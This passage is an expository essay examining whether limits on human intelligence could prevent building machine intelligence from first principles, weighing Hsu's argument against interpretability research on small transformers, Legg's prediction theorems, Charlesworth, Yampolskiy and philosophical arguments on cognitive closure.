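# Could the limits of human intelligence stop us from building machine intelligence from first principles?

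## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Some engineers have tried to write the rules for such tasks themselves, from a theory of how the task works. Others write a program that adjusts itself on examples until it performs well, and nearly all of today's leading systems are built this way. First-principles design means building a system from a theory that explains in advance why each part works. Nobody has built a highly intelligent machine that way, and one possible reason is that the theory is too hard for humans.

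The physicist Stephen Hsu made a version of that argument in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a 2015 essay for the science magazine Nautilus. Hsu was then vice-president for research at Michigan State University. He also advised the Chinese genomics company BGI and had helped found its Cognitive Genomics Lab, which explains why much of his essay about computers concerns DNA.

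### Hsu's argument

Hsu describes building AI as a search through an effectively infinite set of possible programs, a few of which behave intelligently. Evolution did this search once by brute force, with trillions of creatures competing over billions of years. Hsu grants that computer hardware is becoming powerful enough to simulate a brain, but says people have little idea how to find the tiny subset of programs worth running on it. He compares confident forecasters to islanders who find wartime aircraft wreckage on the beach and think they could make propellers.

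Hsu then turns to the researchers. A handful of exceptional minds, among them Alan Turing and John von Neumann, led the computer revolution, and the idea of storing a program in memory looks obvious only in hindsight. Hsu suspects that people may already be running into genetic limits, and quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky in support. He thinks AI research strains even very bright people. By 2015, neural networks had begun to beat humans at narrow tasks such as image recognition, but he called the work behind them an "empirical black art".

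The central step in Hsu's argument is that the inner workings of a complex machine intelligence may turn out to be incomprehensible, at least to "the human minds of today". A researcher might stumble on a design that performs better than she can explain, but Hsu finds it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension".

His remedy is to raise human ability through embryo selection and gene editing, which could add about 100 standard deviations by his very rough estimate. Smarter people would invent better machine learning, which would speed up the study of the genome and lead to even smarter people, so he expects humans and machines to advance together.

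Hsu expects "vast machine intellects", but he argues that past some point, steady progress in AI will require smarter people. He hedges the argument's step about comprehension with "may". The stronger conclusion, that human limits will stop us from building machine intelligence, follows only if those smarter people never arrive.

### Three premises

Without the history and the forecasts, the argument needs three claims.

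1. There is a human ceiling, a highest cognitive ability that people can reach.
2. The understanding that advanced machine intelligence calls for lies above that ceiling.
3. Building such a machine requires that understanding.

H is the ceiling on human intelligence, and U is the ability needed to understand the machine. Premise 1 is that H is a fixed number, premise 2 is that U is above H, and premise 3 is that people cannot build the machine unless somebody reaches U. If all three are true, people cannot build it until H rises. The conclusion depends on all three premises. Without a ceiling, somebody may eventually reach U, however high it is. If U is below H, understanding the machine is difficult but possible. If building does not require understanding, people may build a machine that none of them understands. Even if a premise is false, cost or a shortage of data could still stop people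 from building the machine. A reader who gives premise 1 a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise the same chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a 34 per cent chance.

"Ceiling" can mean the limit on the intelligence of people now alive, or of any person human genes could produce. Hsu's remedy of gene editing would achieve nothing unless the ceiling is low for people now alive and much higher for people with edited genes. Evidence that human genes could produce far more intelligent people therefore supports his remedy, but counts against the idea that no human could ever build machine intelligence from first principles.

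Premise 3 has to be that people have too little time and computing power to search blindly for intelligence, so they need comprehension to narrow the search. It cannot be the stronger claim that intelligence never arises without comprehension, because Hsu's own starting point is that evolution produced minds without understanding anything.

Finally, "understanding" must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. People might be incapable of one kind of understanding but need only a different kind, which they can readily achieve, to build machine intelligence. Each premise would then sound right on its own, but the argument would fail. Neural networks make this a real possibility.

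### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer holds many units called neurons, loosely modelled on brain cells. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A picture or a sentence goes in as numbers, and scores for the possible answers come out.

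The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer, works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would shrink the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Then it repeats the procedure. For the largest systems, developers use billions or trillions of examples and run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In an image network, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper layers faces, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

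People choose the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the layers connect), the data, the objective that defines an error, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. The learned mechanism is the computation that training produces in the weights. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The recipe is also much smaller than the mechanism. According to Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights.

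A person can therefore understand, or fail to understand, three different things: the recipe, the learned mechanism, and why the network gave a particular answer to a particular question. The field called interpretability tries to explain the learned mechanism. A person can also follow the recipe without knowing why it works, as a cook can follow instructions without knowing any chemistry. In his encyclopaedia article *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Claus Beisbart notes that computer scientists struggle to explain why a system produces a certain output and why some models do so well on new data. An explanation of that success would be a theory of why the recipe works, and first-principles design would need such a theory beforehand.

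*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) takes a test for understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. We understand a network if we can say something about how it will behave without simulating it in detail. For artificial networks, researchers already have every connection, the learning rule and the entire training history, and they can copy the weights and run them, but by Feynman's test that alone doesn't count as any understanding.

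### A network that learns to add

The gap between recipe and mechanism exists even in a network that adds numbers as a clock does. On an ordinary clock, 10 plus 3 makes 1, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and the clock can have any number of hours.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to add on a clock of 97 hours and to perform other operations. Each number reached the network as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The paper gives the full recipe. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, and it was trained for up to 100,000 updates on part of the addition table. It learned to fill in the rest. Often it memorised its examples first and stayed near chance on the missing entries for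 a long time before reaching perfect scores. The paper calls this late jump grokking. A plot of some of the trained weights showed the numbers lying in a circle, which hinted at how the network added, but the paper did not explain the steps. Anybody could therefore repeat the recipe without knowing how the resulting network did its sums.

The account came a year later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on a clock of 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and 40,000 passes through them. Then they took the weights apart. The mechanism they found has these steps, for inputs a and b:

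- The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
- It combines them by a school trigonometry formula, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and by the matching formula for the sine.
- For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

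One circle is barely enough, since the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Different wrong answers come close on each circle, so when the network adds the scores together, the correct answer clearly scores highest. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95 per cent.

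In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a clever reader could have worked this out from the recipe. They trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock and found that small changes in the settings or the random starting weights could produce a different mechanism, even with the same training data. Some networks added angles as above. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and computed which slice of the disc it fell in, like a slice of pizza. The pizza method is weak when the two numbers sit almost opposite each other, because their midpoint lands near the centre, where all the slices meet. Someone who knows that a network uses this method can predict which sums will give it trouble before running it. Unlike knowledge of the recipe alone, this knowledge passes Feynman's test.

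The mechanism does not always vary so much. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Neo (2024) studied 46 networks that added or subtracted long numbers and differed in size, task and starting weights. The accurate ones shared the same basic mechanism. Even so, Quirke and Neo worked out this mechanism by studying networks they had already made accurate. They had identified the sums that the networks got wrong, chiefly those with long chains of carrying, and added more of these to the training data. Most of the resulting networks were over 99.999 per cent accurate.

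Whether understanding came before improvement matters for premise 3. Power and colleagues improved their training recipe by trying variations, and found that weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes. They had a partial guess about why. Lillicrap and Kording argue more generally that knowing a system's learning rule, architecture and objective is far more useful for altering or improving it than knowing its finished weights. On a podcast in the summer of 2026, Hsu (2026) described researchers improving models in a "brute force-ish" way and judging new architectures by results. That is in some tension with what he found hard to imagine in 2015, though the new architecture he gave as an example also drew on a good deal of mathematical insight into training. These points give reason to doubt that building machine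 intelligence requires knowledge of the learned mechanism, but they leave open how much theory of the recipe it requires.

### Who has to understand

A claim that something is incomprehensible must also say to whom. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything relevant about it. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies this definition to machine learning. The philosopher Boge and Paul Grünke built a scale on it. A process is opaque to an agent who does not know all its relevant elements, essentially opaque to an agent who cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no agent can. Premise 2 needs something much closer to fundamental opacity, but present ignorance establishes only the first degree.

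One person's failure to understand a machine does not settle the question, because a community can divide the work. One researcher may know how a network handles grammar and another how it does arithmetic, while nobody understands the whole network. This is often enough for building things. Hsu's Nautilus essay contains a good example, though he uses it for another purpose. Only a fraction of a percent of people understand quantum physics well, yet by some estimates 10 to 30 per cent of modern economic output depends on it. Hsu could reply that one person has to make certain leaps alone, as he thinks Turing and von Neumann did. The ablest individual would then set the limit, and a larger community would help only by making such individuals more likely.

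Tools also shift the boundary. After researchers worked out how networks add on a clock face, networks that multiply on one looked much messier. Researchers had used the same tool on both, a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into simple waves, and found that the multiplying networks used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the tool and shows that the network looks simple under a version of the Fourier transform made for multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3 to the power 2, and 6 is 3 to the power 3. Adding the powers gives 3 to the power 5, which is 5 on that clock, and so is 2 times 6. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that, for a network that receives only symbols, this kind of multiplication is addition with the numbers renamed. The idea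 was in print for four years before anyone used it to read the weights, and using it required no increase in human intelligence.

That case fits Beisbart's (2026) argument, in a separate book chapter, that part of what people call opacity is simply a lack of informative higher-level descriptions. But the network is very small, and a large one may not have such a short description. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand networks trained on complex tasks, that such understanding may be impossible for anyone, or that it may be possible only for minds beyond the human, such as future AI systems. Hsu's argument depends on something like the last possibility. If nobody could ever understand the machine, raising human intelligence would not bring the comprehension he thinks progress requires.

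## Mathematical arguments: can a mind or a theory capture a more complex system?

Some writers have tried to establish premise 2 by general argument, without looking at any particular machine. Most start from the idea that a mind or a theory can capture only what is simpler than itself. This idea is older than modern AI, and its early versions were informal.

### Hayek and von Neumann

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), described explanation as a kind of model-building. The brain builds a model by classifying, or sorting events into kinds that it treats alike. Hayek proposed that anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies. If so, no brain can fully explain itself or another brain of equal complexity. Hayek called this an absolute limit, as opposed to practical limits that people can hope to keep reducing, such as our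 inability to forecast the shape of a particular ocean wave.

The proposition is false as a claim about classifying in general. A one-line program can sort thousand-digit numbers into odd and even by checking the last digit, though most of those numbers are far more complex than the program. It is plausible only if the classifier has to register every feature that affects how the object behaves. Hayek did mean a full explanation that covers all those features, but he thought people could often manage without one. Someone who knows how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a steady speed has an "explanation of the principle", even if she cannot say exactly where the hands of a given clock will be. Hayek offered his own book as an explanation of the principle for the mind.

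Hayek also used the limit outside psychology. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), a chapter on his thought, scholars commonly read it as support for his case against "constructivist rationalism", the belief that people can design a society by reason alone. Designing a society this way is a social counterpart of designing a machine from first principles. But the limit is hard to apply to machines because Hayek gave no way to measure whether a machine is more complex than a brain.

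In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann asked how long a description of a behaviour has to be. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theorem that a finite network of simplified neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Either the description or the network can therefore specify the behaviour, so it makes sense to ask which is shorter.

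Simple behaviour can be described more briefly than the mechanism that produces it, but von Neumann doubted that this was true of vision. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps, or are only hinted at by an artist's shading. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of our ability to see that two shapes are alike. A complete description of that ability might fill thousands or millions of volumes. He suspected that at this level of complexity a real object might be "the simplest description of itself", in which case the wiring of the visual brain would be the shortest description of visual likeness.

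Trained networks partly support von Neumann's view, since nobody has written down the rules by which they recognise objects. But he compared a network only with a verbal account of what it does, not with a recipe for training it. Such a recipe can be short (apart from the training data) even if every account of the finished system is long.

In the same lecture, von Neumann thought it unlikely that people could make much more complex automata without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", which is close to premise 3. He also warned against assuming that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simpler ones. So a mind may be able to make something more complex than itself even if it cannot understand it.

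### Legg's question

Neither man had an exact measure of complexity. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently defined one in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another programming language can change these values, but only by up to a fixed amount that is the same for every object.

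Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this measure to ask whether a short theory of learning could also be a very general one. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. His setting needs three definitions:

- A sequence is an endless list of 0s and 1s. It is computable if some program prints it, bit after bit, for ever.
- A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and, after a finite time, outputs one bit as its guess at what comes next.
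- A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of wrong guesses on it.

Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data, so anything impossible for it is also impossible for a real machine. He chose prediction because much else depends on it. A machine that acts to earn rewards, for example, has to predict which actions will earn them.

Solomonoff published an elegant theory of universal prediction in 1964. Its predictions are a weighted vote among all the programs that could have generated the data so far, with shorter programs given more weight. The method learns every computable sequence, and people understand it well, but no program can carry out the calculation. Legg asked whether a computer could run anything comparable.

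### A sequence that the predictor always gets wrong

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can compute a sequence that it always gets wrong by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, if the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

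| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The construction gives the simple sequence 10101…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. An obvious fix is to guess the opposite of the last bit, starting with 0. This new predictor learns 10101… after one mistake. But the same construction now gives 11111…, which the new predictor always gets wrong and the old one learned easily. A cleverer predictor that learns both sequences will still get every bit of some other sequence wrong.

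The bad sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can print it using a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions for flipping each guess. If p is the predictor, ω its bad sequence and c the length of those extra instructions, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. If the predictor gives probabilities, the construction picks whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor does no better than random guessing.

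The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a logic of scientific inference. As Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents it, Putnam required a universal method to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to be computable itself, but no method can meet both requirements.

### Why a general predictor has to be complex

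Legg therefore considered a weaker requirement, that a predictor p only has to learn every sequence whose complexity is at most n. The argument for how complex p must be has three steps.

1. By the construction above, p has a bad sequence ω, which it never learns.
2. Since p learns everything of complexity up to n, ω must have a complexity greater than n.
3. But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c. So K(p) is greater than n − c.

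A predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it can be sure of learning. Legg also shows that a predictor with a complexity of about n bits can learn every sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. Some of these programs stall, and the predictor stores the number that print for ever, h. It runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough bits, then uses one whose output matches the data so far to predict the next bit. Eventually it has seen enough data to tell the h sequences apart, and it makes no more mistakes. Storing h takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. No program can calculate h for every n, because a short predictor could then calculate h instead of storing it, which would contradict the first result.

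Legg concludes that elegant, highly general theories of prediction that a computer could run "simply do not exist". His theorem is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that first-principles design must fail, so its scope matters.

Legg's theorem covers predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. His paper also shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences of enormous complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if it starts with a billion coin tosses. A short program that looks for repeating blocks learns every repeating sequence, even if the block is a billion bits long. Legg counts the complexity of the learning procedure, p, but not that of the data, so p is more like a training recipe that goes on learning than a finished network. A short recipe can therefore learn a great deal of complicated structure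 from data, but by the theorem it will fail on some sequences not much more complex than the recipe itself.

Those failures may matter little in practice, because Legg proves that the sequences only a complex predictor can learn are extraordinarily slow to compute. One fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, always prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so any sequence a real computer could print would easily meet it. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first whose output matches them, and uses its next bit as the prediction.

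This predictor is simple but too slow to be practical. It could take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to predict the bit after the fiftieth. If speed counts as well as length, the original problem returns, because every simple, fast predictor fails on some simple sequence that takes hardly longer to compute than the predictor's own guesses. Legg acknowledges that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors and consider how quickly the predictors learn, which is much harder to analyse. His theorems do not establish whether a short, fast program can learn the sequences people care about, such as text, images and experimental results.

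Sterkenburg concludes from the same mathematics that researchers should work out what a given learning method assumes and which data suit it, because every method that a computer can run favours some patterns over others. He applies this to deep neural networks, whose bias towards simple functions other researchers have begun to measure. A theory of why the recipe works on the data we actually have would cover only one method and the data that suit it, and Legg's theorem does not rule out such a theory.

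### Gödel's theorem and the case for experiment

Legg's second result concerns proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every proof. He showed that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it contains neither a proof nor a disproof of some arithmetical statements. It also contains no proof of its own consistency.

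Legg adapts an argument that Chaitin used to prove Gödel's theorem. For any formal system F and number n, he considers a program that goes through all the proofs in F one by one, looking for a proof that some particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. When the program finds one, it prints that predictor and stops.

The search program is short. It contains only the rules of F, the search instructions and the number n, and even a million takes only about 30 bits to write. Suppose the fixed part takes 1,000 bits. If the search ever succeeded for n equal to a million, a program of 1,030 bits would have printed the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be at most about 1,030. But the earlier theorem puts its complexity at about a million or more. So the search never ends, and F contains no such proof. Suitable predictors exist, but above some value of n nobody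 can prove in F that any particular program is one of them. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of F this value is around 1,000, which is low, since 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text.

Legg infers from these results that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". His reasons are that the theory needed for a powerful algorithm would be so complex that people could hardly work with it, and that beyond the threshold the crucial proof does not exist.

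His inference is weaker than it looks, because experiments cannot establish the missing guarantee either. Nobody can test a predictor on all the sequences up to a given complexity, and a predictor that has made mistakes so far may still stop making them later. An experimenter can find out how well a program does on the data she tries, which is often all a builder wants to know. So for a very powerful predictor, the theorem rules out a guarantee that experiments could not provide either. It leaves open how much theory can help a builder with more modest aims.

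Theory can deliver weaker guarantees. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) sets the negative theorems beside positive ones for Bayesian learners, which start with a list of hypotheses, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as data arrive. The error at each step is a standard measure of the gap between two forecasts, and it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with a starting weight of one in a million. If the learner predicts by averaging over all the hypotheses, its total expected error over an endless run is at most 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If it follows only the hypothesis that currently has the highest weight, the proven limit is 21 million. These limits give a designer a reason to prefer averaging before she builds anything, which is what a first-principles theory is supposed to do. However,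 the guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list. When it isn't, a Bayesian learner can fail badly.

Legg's theorems support Hsu's argument less than they might seem to. They do support the view that theory alone will not get people all the way to a universal learner. But the proofs don't depend on anything specific to humans, so a person with edited genes or a machine that proves theorems would face the same limit in the same formal system. Adding axioms raises the threshold, but no finite set of axioms removes it. On Boge and Grünke's scale, whatever the theorems make opaque is opaque to every agent, so smarter people would not help. Legg also recommends continuing by experiment, which is the kind of progress that Hsu found hard to imagine.

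### Can people comprehend a simulation of themselves?

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth has made a rigorous argument related to Hayek's claim that a brain can never fully explain itself. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), he asks whether humans could ever fully comprehend human cognition. He uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's test of understanding, which holds that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer as an algorithm. To meet this test for human cognition, people would have to write and comprehend a program that gives the same answers as a human does. Charlesworth notes that writing a program that teaches itself from data does not meet the test.

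In a 1951 lecture on a similar question, Gödel argued that either no machine can match the human mind, or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve. But his argument treated human reasoning as a consistent formal system, and Charlesworth explains why that assumption is fragile. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A reasoner who follows its rules and accepts both a statement and its opposite, even once, can therefore prove every statement, including the one that was supposed to be beyond her. A single error anywhere in human thought would undermine the argument, and people make errors constantly. Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical mistakes in their research. In 1879 and 1880, two mathematicians published proofs that four colours are enough for any map, and it took others more than a decade to show that each proof was wrong.

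Charlesworth's theorem avoids the problem by assuming nothing about how a person reasons. It considers only her answer, if any, to each question. Her first answer counts, and she may not get outside help. Each question is about whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever, and she has to choose between "it stops" and "it does not stop". Charlesworth offers both statements because otherwise somebody who answered "true" to everything would be right about every true statement by luck.

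By the theorem, at least one of two things holds for any such person. Either no program can accurately reproduce her answers, or there is a particular question of this kind that she cannot answer correctly. The proof uses the same trick as Legg's bad sequence:

1. Suppose a program S gives the same answers as the person.
2. Build a second program, D, that contains S and uses it to answer the question "Does D stop?"
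3. If S answers that D stops, D runs for ever. If S answers that D does not stop, D stops.

Either answer is wrong, and since S gives the same answers as the person, hers is wrong too. If she never answers, D waits forever and she has still not given the correct answer. The argument holds no matter how many other mistakes she makes. It also applies to a team of people using computers, provided that S reproduces the whole team's answers.

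This limit on self-knowledge is real but narrow. The person might follow every line of S and be able to say what nearly all of it does, but she cannot correctly answer one question about D, a program built to contradict her. Somebody else often can. If she says that D stops, an onlooker who knows how D works can see at once that it will run for ever. Similarly, nobody can truthfully say "I am now silent", although other people can truthfully say it of her.

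Charlesworth's theorem applies to software that reproduces the people who are trying to understand it. An AI system could be highly intelligent without doing that, so the theorem does not show that people could not understand an AI system superior to themselves, although Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if they couldn't. People with higher intelligence would have their own unanswerable question, and so would an AI system trying to understand a copy of itself. The theorem does not rule out building or running the simulation. Charlesworth says that the limit applies however people got the software, even if an infallible intelligence gave it to them.

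### Yampolskiy's arguments about advanced AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims that people will be unable to understand some decisions of an advanced AI system, which Hsu's argument requires. Unexplainability, as he defines it, means that no explanation of certain decisions can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both definitions require perfect accuracy, and Yampolskiy grants that an explanation "can be inaccurate and comprehensible".

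His main example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about the applicant. If the bank reports all 100 facts and all the weights, the applicant learns nothing. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate because it leaves out 98 others that also contributed.

But a fact can contribute to a decision without changing the outcome. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points, her income and debts give her 10, and the other 98 facts could add at most 20. Then the bank can tell her that her income and debts ruled out a loan whatever else was true of her. This explanation is short and accurate. It leaves out her exact score, but she asked only why the bank refused her. We would need experiments to find out whether large networks allow many explanations of this kind, and the example does not show that they cannot.

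Yampolskiy supports the general claim with an argument from compression. He reasons that a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep all the relevant information. This makes it a form of lossless compression, like a zip file, and no lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one string of each length can't be shortened.

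The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that some strings are incompressible, and trained weights are not arbitrary strings. Nanda and colleagues found that a trigonometry formula and five frequencies could describe how their network added on a 113-hour clock. It would also be hard to show that a particular large network has no short description. Chaitin proved that every formal system has a fixed limit, and that the system cannot prove any particular object's complexity is above that limit, even when it is. But a short description may exist without anyone being able to find it.

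Compression is also the wrong test of an explanation. The clock network's training program, together with the number that fixes its random choices, is a short description from which a suitable computer can regenerate the weights exactly. But someone who has only this program does not know that the network adds by using sines and cosines. The account by Nanda and colleagues explains how the network adds, even though it loses information by leaving out the exact weights.

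Yampolskiy's second argument is that a human mind can never fully understand some possible minds, because it has a finite number of possible states and they have far more. This assumes that understanding a system requires a separate mental state for each of the system's states. A row of light switches is a counterexample. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so a long enough row has more states than any brain, yet people can understand it because one simple rule covers every switch. The argument does show that nobody can hold every detail of a much larger system in mind at once, which is also the sensible part of Hayek's claim.

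Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel, arguing that if we match decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, some decisions must be unexplainable because some true conjectures are unprovable. He admits that the matching need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. This undermines the argument, because without shared meaning we can't infer anything about decisions from a fact about conjectures. Besides, any single decision by a computer is the result of a finite calculation, and a record of that calculation proves that this program, given this input, produced this output. The record may be far too long for a person to read, but that problem has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem. The theorem could matter for broader claims, such as that a system will never make a certain kind of mistake on any input.

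Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that some ideas demand a minimum level of intelligence. He infers this from university admissions, where courses select students by test scores and applicants in mathematical subjects average 163 on the quantitative part of the American graduate entrance test, against 148 for history. Nobody has ever had a measured IQ above 250, so any concept that requires more would be beyond all of us, and he thinks the barrier may be much lower in practice.

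The argument does not show that any such concept exists. The test scores are group averages, and they do not establish a minimum below which a person cannot learn the subject. IQ is also a poor measure of how difficult an idea is, because it ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, an IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. The bell curve predicts that about one person in 10²³ would reach that level, so no test could be checked against real people there. The difficulty of an idea also depends on how people write it down, as it did with the network that multiplies on a clock face.

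Even so, this argument fits Hsu's case better than the theorems do, because greater intelligence would help here. If an idea required an IQ of 300, no one alive today could grasp it, but the people Hsu imagines, with 100 extra standard deviations of intelligence, could. Such a barrier would have to come from the nature of human minds, a possibility philosophers call cognitive closure.

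## Philosophical arguments about problems the human mind cannot solve

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that property or theory. Closure is different from ignorance, in that people who did not yet know the structure of DNA were ignorant of how heredity worked but able to find out, while a dog could never find out, even with unlimited time.

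McGinn calls closure absolute if no possible mind could solve the problem, and relative if some minds could. Armadillos' closure to arithmetic is relative, because humans can do arithmetic. Hsu's argument also depends on relative closure, because he thinks people with edited genes might understand machines that the rest of us can't.

### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can solve in principle, and mysteries, which they cannot. The idea grew out of his work on language. In his theory, children learn to speak quickly because they have an inborn "universal grammar", a set of principles that all human languages share. These principles also prevent children from picking up a language that breaks them. As Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Chomsky thinks people also have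 an inborn "science forming faculty", which makes some theories available to us but not others, so alien scientists with a different faculty might understand things we never will.

Hsu's evidence from Chomsky is *Things No Amount of Learning Can Teach*, a 1983 interview with John Gliedman in *Omni* magazine. Chomsky's main example of a likely mystery is free will. He says that people have worked on it for thousands of years without progress and "don't even have bad ideas" about the answer. He compares them to a rat that will always fail a certain maze because it cannot look at the maze in the right way. He calls this a hunch, "no more than a guess".

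Gliedman then asked whether genetic barriers to progress were becoming obvious in some areas of art and science. Chomsky thought this had happened in physics and mathematics. Many of the brightest students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who would have chosen physics twenty years earlier, were choosing biology. He thought part of the reason was that biology still offered discoveries "within the range of an intelligent human being". Hsu quotes this passage in Nautilus.

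The full interview supports Hsu less than the extract does. Much of Chomsky's answer is about the gap between ordinary people and specialists. He says he could listen to modern music forever without following it, though professionals can, and he likens a gifted mathematician's mind to an exceptional runner's legs. That fits Hsu's belief that progress depends on rare people, but it does not show that those people have reached their limit. Chomsky also calls it "a matter of judgment" whether the change has happened, and says we are "well short of real stagnation", partly because most of the human race has not yet had the chance to contribute. The MIT students are weak evidence in any case, because bright students also move to a subject when new methods make discoveries easier there.

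Even the comparison with language partly counts against closure. When Gliedman asked Chomsky about an alien language that violated universal grammar, Chomsky replied that people could not learn it the way they learn English or Swahili, but would have to approach it "slowly and laboriously", as generations of scientists have studied physics. So when one human faculty fails, people may still be able to gain the same knowledge more slowly by another route.

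Judged by the signs that made Chomsky suspect a mystery, neural networks look more like a problem that humans may be able to solve. Researchers have plenty of ideas about them, good and bad, and have made some progress, for instance in understanding small networks that do modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock.

### Fodor's argument from the structure of the mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Vlerick sets it out in four steps:

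1. Human minds have a built-in structure. (A brick has no such structure, and it has no beliefs either.)
2. That structure limits which thoughts a human mind can have.
3. A mind with such limits cannot grasp some truths about the world.
4. So there are truths that humans cannot grasp.

Vlerick accepts the first two steps but rejects the third. He points out that a limit on how we represent things need not limit what we can represent. One creature might locate a point on a map by two coordinates, while another divides the map into squares and keeps dividing the square that contains the point. Even if neither could use the other's system, both could locate the same point as precisely as they liked. Similarly, each programming language has a rigid grammar that forbids most strings of symbols, but people can use any of the common ones to write every program that a computer could run, given enough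 memory.

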